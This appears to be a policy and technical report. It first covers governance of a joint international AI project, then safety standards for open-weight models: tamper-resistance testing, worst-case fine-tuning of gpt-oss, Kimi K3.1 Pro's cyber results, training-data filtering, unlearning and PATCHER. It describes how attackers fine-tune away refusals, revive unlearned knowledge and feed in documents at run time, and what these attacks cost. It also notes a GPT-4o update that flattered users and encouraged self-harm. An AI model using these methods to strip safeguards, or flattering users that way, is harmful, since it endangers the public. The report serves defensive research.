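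Congress could give an American board its powers, but a consortium would have to write its board's powers into the treaty. It would also have to decide which governments receive a warning. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Sending the project's warnings to all nine capitals would create more chances for leaks, but if only Washington received them, the other founders might learn of a danger too late to use their shut-off switches.

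### A joint project as a reason to lift limits

Some researchers would begin with an international agreement that limits everyone's AI development. A joint project could be one condition for relaxing the limits. Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an agreement should end only after several conditions were met, including the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". Other developers would remain restricted.

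Finke assessed this idea and other possible conditions in July 2026, using four tests. The tests are accuracy (how well a condition reflects a real fall in risk), verifiability (how easily everyone can tell that it has been met), whether governments keep their freedom to decide for themselves, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful example.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
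|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |

A joint project does well only on verifiability, which Finke ranks third in importance, after accuracy and sovereignty. Anyone can see whether the project exists. But as with MAGIC, having no rivals would only give it more time for safety work. Governments may also be reluctant to create the project because it might become powerful relative to any single member. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force for everyone by staying out.

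The fixed period of restraint that Finke prefers would last five years. If governments couldn't agree in that time on the new organization's conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. The notice period is meant to give members time to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up.

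Under this plan, development could resume within the joint project. Creating the project would then be necessary but not sufficient for relaxing the limits, and Scher and colleagues treat it the same way. Their condition also requires "due caution", which is the difficult part to verify. The project's internal safeguards could help, because an outside body could check whether the project had passed its checkpoints, published its audits and obeyed its own board.

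### One project as a prize

The obvious objection to a single project is that it concentrates risk. A spy who steals its weights gets the best AI in the world. An error in training affects every country that uses the model, and those countries have no independently built model to fall back on. Whoever takes control of the project, whether a president, a general or a group of employees, faces no comparable rival.

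A strong reply, for theft and loss of control, is that several competing developers are several separate points of failure, and a failure at any one of them may be disastrous. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of losing control of a catastrophically dangerous model. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project would be worse overall only if it were more than four times as dangerous as each of the five. It could also be less dangerous than any of them, because it would have more time.

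This reply doesn't work for the risk of capture. If a would-be dictator takes control of one of five companies, the other four can still help people resist, but if there is only one project, no other developer is left to help them.

Forethought expects the member governments to check one another. It says few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a decision that needs several leaders' agreement is much safer than one a single leader can make. For example, if each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse the project, the chance that a majority of them did would be about one in a thousand.

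But the argument assumes that the leaders need one another's agreement. In Forethought's plan, the United States would make the ordinary decisions and host half of the computing power. Nobody has yet built a switch or lock that could reliably stop the United States from taking over. If those precautions failed, the risk in this example would be the 10% chance that one particular leader wanted to abuse the project. Leaders' ambitions may not be independent either, because a crisis that tempts one government to seize emergency powers could tempt its allies too.

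A consortium could reduce the danger while keeping the ban on outside training. Forethought's proposal allows the project to hire more than one company, so two could build separate models and test each other's work. An error in one model would then be less likely to affect the whole project, although thieves would have two targets. The founders could also delay the largest training runs until engineers had tested the switches and divided keys against a team acting as a hostile host government. If the precautions failed, several well-regulated developers might be safer than one project that its most powerful member could seize.

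## Setting a safety standard for open-weight models and testing against it

The locks, switches and inspections that would protect a consortium's model depend on someone controlling the computers it runs on. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. Before building that protection, the developer must decide which harmful abilities to guard against, who might try to bring them out, and how much effort those people would make.

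### Why ordinary safeguards fail on published weights

Developers of closed models can ban people who keep making dangerous requests, but the developer of an open-weight model can't cut off someone running a private copy. That person can also run the model without safety filters and train it to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

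In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Refusals and filters are still worth including. Tse and colleagues note that they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give companies that build on the model a starting point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users have neither the skill nor the desire to remove these safeguards. But a safety standard for open-weight models has to focus on highly motivated attackers, who are the greater worry and may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

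### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, when people would still have existing models and other tools. A model that explains what any university textbook explains adds almost no risk by doing so, even if its answer looks alarming. Nobody can measure expected harm directly, so developers compare test scores instead.

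Used alone, this comparison can allow a series of small increases that add up to a dangerous model. Suppose developers agree that a new model is acceptable if it scores no more than 3 points above the best one already public. If the best model scores 40 and models become dangerous at 60, seven acceptable releases could raise the score to 61. OpenAI's researchers warn about this pattern in their study of gpt-oss. A standard therefore needs an absolute limit as well. That limit becomes harder to defend once another developer has crossed it, because holding back then prevents less harm, so it works best if developers adopt it together.

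### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how much effort, data and money it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the model. Casper and colleagues think enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make undoing it require more of all three. Researchers test a safeguard by attacking it themselves and recording the effort, data and money they used.

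| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Adjustments to the weights before the safeguard fails | One step may use a few examples or hundreds, and thousands of steps can be quick |
| Data | Examples the attacker needs | An AI model may be able to write them |
| Cost | The attacker's computing bill | It falls as chips improve, and may leave out failed attempts and experts' time |
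| Skill | The expertise an attack requires | One expert can share the altered model with everyone |

Resistance measured in training steps sounds more impressive than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of steps, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard that lasts a hundred times longer than its predecessor is a technical achievement, but it will stop hardly anyone if it raises the cost of an attack from 20 cents to $20. It is also unclear whether attackers would have much trouble finding suitable training data.

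Test results depend heavily on who runs the attack. Researchers who propose a defense often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack these defenses, the best last only several hundred training steps.

Many tests also stop too early. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) continued the same attack on six defenses, across four open-weight models, for three passes through the training data. In all 72 runs with a defense, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. A real attacker has no reason to stop when the researchers' budget runs out. Testers should therefore continue until the safeguard fails or they have spent as much as a serious attacker would, and report intermediate results.

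The largest models are much more expensive to retrain, but this protects them less than it seems to. As Tse and colleagues explain, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The protection therefore depends on the cost to the first capable person willing to share the result, since others can then use the modified model for almost nothing.

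A useful standard might require a model to score below 30% on a named test even after an expert team has spent $2 million and three months trying to remove its safeguards. These numbers are only illustrative, but an outsider could check whether a model met them. A standard that requires a model to resist 5,000 training steps is easier to meet and gives much less information about who could misuse the model.

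### A test procedure

A developer can turn this into a test as follows:

1. Choose the harmful abilities that matter. These should be abilities that could cause severe harm and that attackers currently lack, such as troubleshooting the production of a biological weapon. A long list of mildly offensive outputs would use up testers' time.
2. Set the limits before seeing any results. Afterwards, people who have spent months on a model will be tempted to find reasons why its score is acceptable.
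3. Measure the model as released. This shows what people can do with it if they don't alter it.
4. Measure it again after experts have tried hard to make it dangerous. They should remove its refusals, train it on the harmful task, give it useful tools and try other kinds of modification, because a safeguard that survives one kind may fail against another.
5. Compare it with existing models, preferably after putting the same effort into modifying them.

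CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, made this kind of comparison for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward a working cyberattack. It beat GLM-5.2, the previous leading open-weight model. K3 therefore extended what people could do with open weights, regardless of what closed models could do at the time.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

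When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported training it to do harm as a safety test before release. Developers of earlier models had mostly reported how often the unmodified model refused unsafe requests.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test they ran at OpenAI. They imagined attackers who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as those attackers, using OpenAI's most effective methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models.

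Further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to make one version better at biology and another better at hacking. The biology version was trained with a web browser, and the hacking version was trained on security puzzles in an isolated computer environment.

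The limit was the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3, one of its closed models, was below this level, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 as a baseline. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent the answers attackers might get by tricking the public version.

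| Test | Result for gpt-oss after modification |
|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point above o3 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below o3 and human experts; slightly above DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Below o3, but above the approximate expert score of 20% |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below o3, but clearly above other open-weight models |
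| Outside biology tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About level with o3 on average; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3, with no clear improvement from the extra training |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

Measuring only the released model can be misleading. On the test with long answers, the released version scored about zero because it refused to answer, but the modified version beat the experts.

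OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available to attackers, and this helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights.

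The team did not train the other open-weight models for harm as it had gpt-oss, so the comparison probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Any such error is on the cautious side, but other shortcuts might have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The dataset used to train gpt-oss for harm was fairly small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for the real task.

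Repeated attempts could make up for some of the model's weakness at hacking. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. So many failures would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden in a live network, but not someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully addressed five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, even with METR. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the modified model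 fell below the thresholds or confirm that the thresholds stayed the same throughout.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. The review did not cover developers with more resources than the imagined attackers. A biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, giving attackers a more capable model without their having to retrain it themselves.

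### What Moonshot tested in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a more powerful open-weight model in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. That training also made the model better at hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related training material and tasks, and removed them from the version it planned to publish.

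It then tested how well the model could develop working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the release version 81.0%. The older K3 had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal therefore reversed about a sixth of the rise since K3 (9.5 of 57.5 points).

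Few developers publish such a comparison. It shows how much ability the removal took away, whereas OpenAI tried to find out how much a determined attacker could add. Maier describes no attempt to train the missing ability back in. The 90.5% gives a rough idea of what an attacker might recover, though someone who trained the model specifically for hacking might do better.

Moonshot's stated limit is that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it maintains that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. An outside test supports the claim about timing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot was due to publish K3.1 Pro's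 weights.

But only selected partners had Mythos 5, while the public got the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. Few attackers could use Mythos 5 in June, whereas anyone with enough computing power can now run K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's three-month rule in effect gives no weight to the safeguards on closed models. A better measure of marginal risk would compare an open model with the help attackers can already get, including by tricking a closed model.

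### The November 2026 framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, covers every stage from planning a model to monitoring it after release. It adapts an earlier framework that often assumed the developer would keep control of the model.

| Stage | What the developer does | What is different for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Lists possible harms from misuse and accidents | The developer can't see misuse, and a flaw can spread to every product built on the model |
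| Risk thresholds | Defines unacceptable outcomes and early warning signs | Limits on ability have to be lower, because the developer can't restrict use later |
| Risk analysis | Tests for danger before development, before release and afterwards | Tests have to include modified versions and comparisons with existing models |
| Risk evaluation | Puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone | The rating depends on whether safeguards will survive further training |
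| Risk mitigation | Reduces the risk until it is acceptable | Most of the work has to happen before release, starting with the training data |
| Risk governance | Assigns responsibility and publishes evidence | Hosting platforms and companies that adapt the model need their own checks |

The thresholds depend on what experts could make the model do, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model might therefore be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next, for instance if companies that sell synthetic DNA have started screening orders by then.

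A developer can publish a green model in full, as long as modified versions would also be acceptably safe. A yellow model needs staged or restricted access, perhaps starting with approved researchers. If a model is red, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to be red after publication, only others can still limit the harm, such as platforms by removing copies and defenders by preparing for attacks.

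This sequence is sensible, but it contains no numerical limits. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment, so two developers could both follow the framework yet put the same model in different zones. Developers would still have to choose tests, a budget for the imagined attackers and a maximum score.

The framework also recommends lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. That saves work on harmless models, but as the frontier advances, a model well below it could eventually be able to help someone build a weapon. The framework's absolute red lines would forbid releasing that model, but a developer that had run only the lighter tests might not discover that the model had crossed one. The amount of testing should depend on how close a model is to the red lines as well as how far it is behind the frontier.

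### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

A test uses only the methods available at the time, but people can keep a published model for years and apply newer ones. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra training and longer reasoning have made some models significantly more capable than their developers advertised. Better software around the model might also turn some of gpt-oss's hacking failures into successes without changing its weights, because many of them came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

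Even a thorough test shows only what the testers managed to make the model do, and later attackers may manage more. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin below its safety limit. To choose the margin, it could retest a year-old model with the latest tools and training methods. If the model's score had risen from 30 to 42, the developer could require new models to score at least 12 points below the limit. That margin would cover only a year of similar progress, but by then newer models may have made the released one less attractive to attackers.

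The developer can also keep the weights private for the first few months and pay outsiders to attack the model. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, training methods or tools change materially. Testing should continue after publication. The results can be used to warn software maintainers or DNA suppliers about a new danger and to learn what the next model has to withstand, even though the published weights can't be recalled.

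Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, prioritize worst-case testing before release. They also want stronger defenses across society, because prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public. The tolerable uncertainty in test results depends on the harm. If tests underestimate a model's hacking ability, software companies can still fix many of the flaws it finds, though some people will be harmed first. Underestimating a model's ability to help make a pandemic virus could kill millions of people before anyone corrected the mistake, which is a strong reason to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start.

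## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Data filtering removes selected material before training, so the model never learns it. Someone who downloads a filtered model can still remove its refusals, but then has to teach it the missing subject.

### How filtering works

A developer filters its training data in six steps:

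1. It defines the topic and collects examples, including harmless text on neighboring subjects.
2. It runs a program that searches every document for suspicious terms. This is cheap, and most documents pass immediately.
3. It uses a classifier, a small AI model trained on the examples, to judge the flagged documents in context. A leaflet about covering your cough and a laboratory protocol may both mention pathogens.
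4. It removes the documents that fail, and may replace them with harmless ones on similar subjects so that the model still learns enough science.
5. It trains the model on the resulting collection.
6. It tests the model on the removed topic, on neighboring subjects and on unrelated ones, and compares the results with those of a model trained on unfiltered data.

The last step is the expensive one, because a fair comparison needs a second model that differs only in its data.

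### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out all six steps and published the details in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and changed only the data. EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab that led the study, points out in a blog post also called *Deep Ignorance* that some companies reported filtering data for safety but did not describe their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made. Companies have reasons to withhold these details, which could help competitors or people suing them over copyright.

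The researchers used WMDP-Bio instead of real instructions for biological weapons. It is a public multiple-choice test of about 1,200 questions on biology that someone might need to know before trying to make such a weapon. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. An AI model extracted about 6,000 telltale terms from these papers, and a program then searched more than 400 million documents and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms.

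The researchers trained the models in two stages, one on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and one on 50 billion tokens with more specialist material. They compared using each of two filters with using none.

| Model | Documents removed from the main stage | Documents removed from the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.42%: everything flagged | 4.96%: only what the classifier also rejected |
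| Strong filter | 8.42%: everything flagged | 9.36%: everything flagged |

In the final stage, the classifier would have kept almost half of the documents that the word search flagged, so a word search alone throws away a lot of harmless science. Running the classifier takes less than 1% as much computing as the training itself.

Scores on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions, in which the model is given each answer separately and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

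On the harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking. Developers apply this method after training to scramble a model's internal activity whenever the model starts to process a dangerous subject.

The researchers also tested general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense, and found no overall loss of unrelated abilities. EleutherAI, however, reports a slight decline in general knowledge with the strong filter. The weak filter had almost the same effect on knowledge of the dangerous subject without that decline, so the classifier was worth the small extra effort.

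### How well the ignorance survived retraining

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They fine-tuned them for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the papers that came with WMDP-Bio, the same kind of papers the test questions came from. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. EleutherAI calls this tamper resistance rather than robustness because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data.

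Circuit breaking failed much sooner than filtering. A little of the same training brought the knowledge back. Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology also brought it back, but not in the filtered models. This fits the idea that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, while filtering leaves little there to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering resisted more than ten times as much tampering as the best methods applied after training.

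That is a big improvement on a very low starting point. The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at about $3 per GPU-hour.

The researchers expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material. Creating the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, so they suggest that a comparable collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. This estimate is weak because part of the $200,000 paid for writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, but dangerous material may be much harder to find than the fairly harmless stand-ins in the WMDP datasets. Nobody knows how much of it a model would need.

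One attempt to strengthen the protection failed. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the papers with false information and added the results to the training data, hoping the model being trained would learn the wrong facts. This often raised its score on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that the text made it familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### What a filtered model can do with a library

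The main limitation of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it at run time. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions, with an AI model's help, based on the summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than chance. When given the relevant summary, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

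Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the summaries. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then gave it the summaries, as an attacker with a copy of the weights can do, every defense they tested failed.

In 2025 the researchers thought this limitation might not matter much, because someone who could find the right documents for a model could also read them. Kyle O'Brien, the study's lead author, has since changed his mind. By autumn 2026, AI agents that ran his experiments were helping him enormously, even though he already knew how to program. He now thinks he judged the danger by the chatbots of the time and made filtering look better than it was. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while, but that open-weight developers urgently need ways to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material, as well as from remembering it.

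His second thoughts are convincing. An expert can give an assistant hundreds of papers and have it compare them, find contradictions between them, and suggest why an experiment failed. A filtered model with good general reasoning could do much of this, so filtering protects best when the necessary documents are hard to get, or against people who don't know which documents to look for.

### Finer filters

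Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a more precise method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A long and useful document may contain only a few dangerous sentences, so they removed individual tokens and kept the rest. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to be dangerous, so they tried to solve the similar problem of removing medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

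To find the medical passages, the researchers looked at which concepts were active inside an existing model as it read a sample of text, and used the results to train a small classifier. The most effective version of the filter replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

They measured the damage by how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the compute they had used. When they removed whole documents instead, it was about one thirtieth. Both filters became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for using them on frontier models.

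On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Filtering out dangerous virology could similarly reduce a model's knowledge of closely related subjects, including vaccine research.

The results on tampering are less reassuring. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject. In the largest models, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much data after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

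O'Brien and colleagues used document filtering and found a tenfold advantage. The two studies removed different subjects, compared filtering with different methods and measured recovery differently, so they don't contradict each other. But a developer shouldn't count on a tenfold advantage from document filtering without testing its own model. Larger models also needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover from either kind of filtering.

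### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of skills

Moonshot has tried something similar on a far larger model. Kimi K3, the starting point for K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in Deep Ignorance. According to Maier, some of the security material that Moonshot removed was scattered through the general training data, and the rest was in exercises for reinforcement learning. Moonshot kept the ordinary programming tasks.

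On Moonshot's test of exploiting flaws in real software, the removal cut the score from 90.5% to 81.0%. That reversed only about a sixth of the gain since K3, which had scored 33.3%. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which might frustrate an attacker with one chance but not one who can keep trying.

The comparison with other open models is more favorable to Moonshot. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored almost five points lower, but would have scored almost five points higher than V4.1-Flash if Moonshot had left the security material in its training data. Removing the material may therefore have prevented some marginal risk, even though K3.1 Pro was still very capable at hacking. But in the AISI test described earlier, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which suggests that its release did extend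 what people could do with open weights.

The effect may have been modest partly because Moonshot started late. The removal could not affect anything K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. General training may also have taught K3.1 Pro to make better use of security knowledge that K3 already had.

Another likely reason is that hacking is largely a skill. Exploiting a flaw in a program takes much the same abilities as fixing it, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out what an unexpected input would do, and trying again when a test fails. Almost any programming task gives a model some practice in these. The removal left the ordinary programming tasks in place, and the release version still gained 47.7 points over K3. Removing all of this practice would make a model bad at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

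O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge because this knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. A model can't easily infer how a certain mutation changed a certain virus if its training data never described the change, and removing the few papers that describe it does little harm to the model's other knowledge.

Making a biological weapon takes skill as well as knowledge, including the ability to work out why a procedure failed, which a multiple-choice test hardly measures. A sufficiently capable model might also work out a missing fact from general biology and chemistry, though a model with 6.9 billion weights is too weak to do so. Removing documents from the training data will probably achieve little if a capable generalist could do the dangerous task without them, so a developer could check this before relying on a filter.

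### Ignorance and good behavior

Filtering limits what a model knows but doesn't train it to behave well. A model trained without any virology texts can still deceive its users or help someone commit fraud.

Removing examples of bad behavior can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered out toxic and other harmful text, then trained the models to behave safely. Some of these models were easier to trick than models that had seen the harmful text. They propose that a model may need to recognize bad behavior to avoid it, and that it needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. If they are right, a developer should filter out dangerous facts but keep many examples of bad behavior and use them to teach the model what not to do.

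A filtered model still needs training in when to refuse, and the type of filter affects how well that training works. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model whose filter removed medical tokens learned this better than the unfiltered one, refusing medical questions twice as often. But the model whose filter removed whole documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer might struggle to train one to refuse questions about dangerous viruses but answer questions about ordinary infections.

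### What filtering costs

The most obvious drawback is that people who need the missing knowledge for good purposes lose it too. A laboratory developing a vaccine may want the same virology as someone planning an attack. Maier reports Moonshot's argument that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. A model that finds fewer flaws is less useful to those teams, and teams without access to a good closed model lose the most.

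Models can use documents they are given, which offers a partial solution. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could filter its training data and let only trusted users connect the model to a database of sensitive material. An open-weight developer could publish the weights of its filtered model and host a version with the database for approved laboratories. Those laboratories would again depend on the developer for work that needs the database, but everyone else could run the model independently.

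Filters also remove useful science if they are too strict and let some dangerous passages through if they are too lenient. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could filter effectively if they set it to flag more text and trained the model with enough compute, but this removed more harmless material.

That loss may become more serious for frontier developers. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that with enough compute and a limited supply of data, it can be best not to filter at all. Large models could learn something useful even from very noisy text. The study did not cover safety filters, but it suggests that removing 8% of the documents could harm a frontier model's performance more than it harmed the small models in Deep Ignorance. It also suggests that large models might learn more from the dangerous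 passages a filter misses. Rathi and Radford's finding that filters work better as models grow suggests the opposite, and only tests on much larger models can resolve the question.

Thorough filtering produces a sorted collection of the material an attacker would want for retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs, even though it contained only stand-ins for real weapons knowledge. A company filtering out the real thing would have to delete its collection or guard it as carefully as unreleased weights.

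Finally, the developer has to decide what to remove before it knows what the model will be able to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, notes that this kind of data curation takes a lot of compute and access to the training process. A hosting platform or a company that adapts the model therefore can't add the protection later. The developer can reduce the risk of a bad choice by first training pairs of small models, one with the filter and one without, and checking how the filter's effects change with model size.

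It will still miss dangers that appear only in the full-sized model. Filtering out the knowledge behind them would mean retraining from scratch, which could cost more than $1 billion for a leading model, according to the 2026 projection given earlier. Few developers would pay that to fix one gap in a filter, so most would try to remove the knowledge from their existing model.

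## Making safeguards survive changes to the weights

A developer that finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model can try to remove it, make the model's refusals hard to train away, or restrict where the weights will run. Researchers have tested most of these methods on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Kimi K3 has at least 350 times as many, so the good results may not hold for a model of its size.

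### Unlearning

To make a finished model unlearn a subject, the developer collects texts on that subject and reverses the usual training, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts those texts less accurately. Other unlearning methods, such as circuit breaking, disrupt the model's internal activity instead. The developer also has to keep training the model on ordinary material so that it doesn't get worse at other subjects.

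Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but it often hides knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues report that training on as few as ten examples has defeated leading unlearning methods.

Casper and colleagues found that dozens of training steps can undo the leading unlearning methods. Methods designed to resist tampering can last longer, up to several hundred steps, but models given the more durable ones tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses, including an adapted unlearning method, on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and all six wore off.

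Unlearning also shares the main weakness of data filtering, which is that a user can give the model the missing facts at run time. Casper and colleagues suggest studying models that never learned a subject to find out what the absence of that knowledge looks like inside a model. Developers could then design unlearning methods to reproduce that state instead of just producing wrong answers.

### Training against simulated tampering

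In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly attacks its own model and adjusts the weights so that the attacks do less damage. Zloczower and colleagues describe a general form of the method. In simplified notation, the developer looks for the weights w that make this total as small as possible:

S(w) + C(w) + λ × R(w′)

- S(w) is the model's safety error, which is high if it answers harmful requests instead of refusing them.
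- C(w) is its error on ordinary tasks. Without this term, a useless model could get an excellent result.
- w′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The attacker starts from w and trains the model to give harmful answers.
- R(w′) is a penalty for what the model does after the attack, such as answering harmful requests.
- λ (lambda) sets how much safety after tampering counts compared with the other two terms.

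The problem has two levels because the attacker's result depends on the developer's choice. At the inner level, the simulated attacker changes w into w′. At the outer level, the developer chooses w, taking that change into account.

This is expensive, because the attack has to be simulated again as w changes. An earlier method called TAR ran a new attack for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper method, PATCHER. It runs an attack of 300 steps, records the total change in the weights, d, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 updates. During those updates it minimizes:

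α × S(w + d) + (1 − α) × S(w)

The first term is the safety error after the recorded attack, and the second is the error of the current model. The researchers set α (alpha) to 0.5, which weighted the two terms equally. When they ignored the second term, the model sometimes became incoherent. They ran 15 rounds of attack and defense, which took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

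They then retrained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. The table shows how often the model answered harmful requests afterwards.

| Source of the harmful examples | With ordinary safety training | With PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| The collection that PATCHER had practiced on | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| A second collection | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 71.4% |

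The protected model still learned the math about as well as the other model. But PATCHER hardly helped against the third collection, and an attacker can choose which examples to use. PATCHER also became less effective as the number of examples grew.

An attack of 2,000 steps on this small model would also cost about $3 at most, assuming a price of $3 per GPU-hour. PATCHER's whole training run took 2.25 GPU-hours and included 4,500 steps of simulated attack, so 2,000 steps should take no more than about one GPU-hour.

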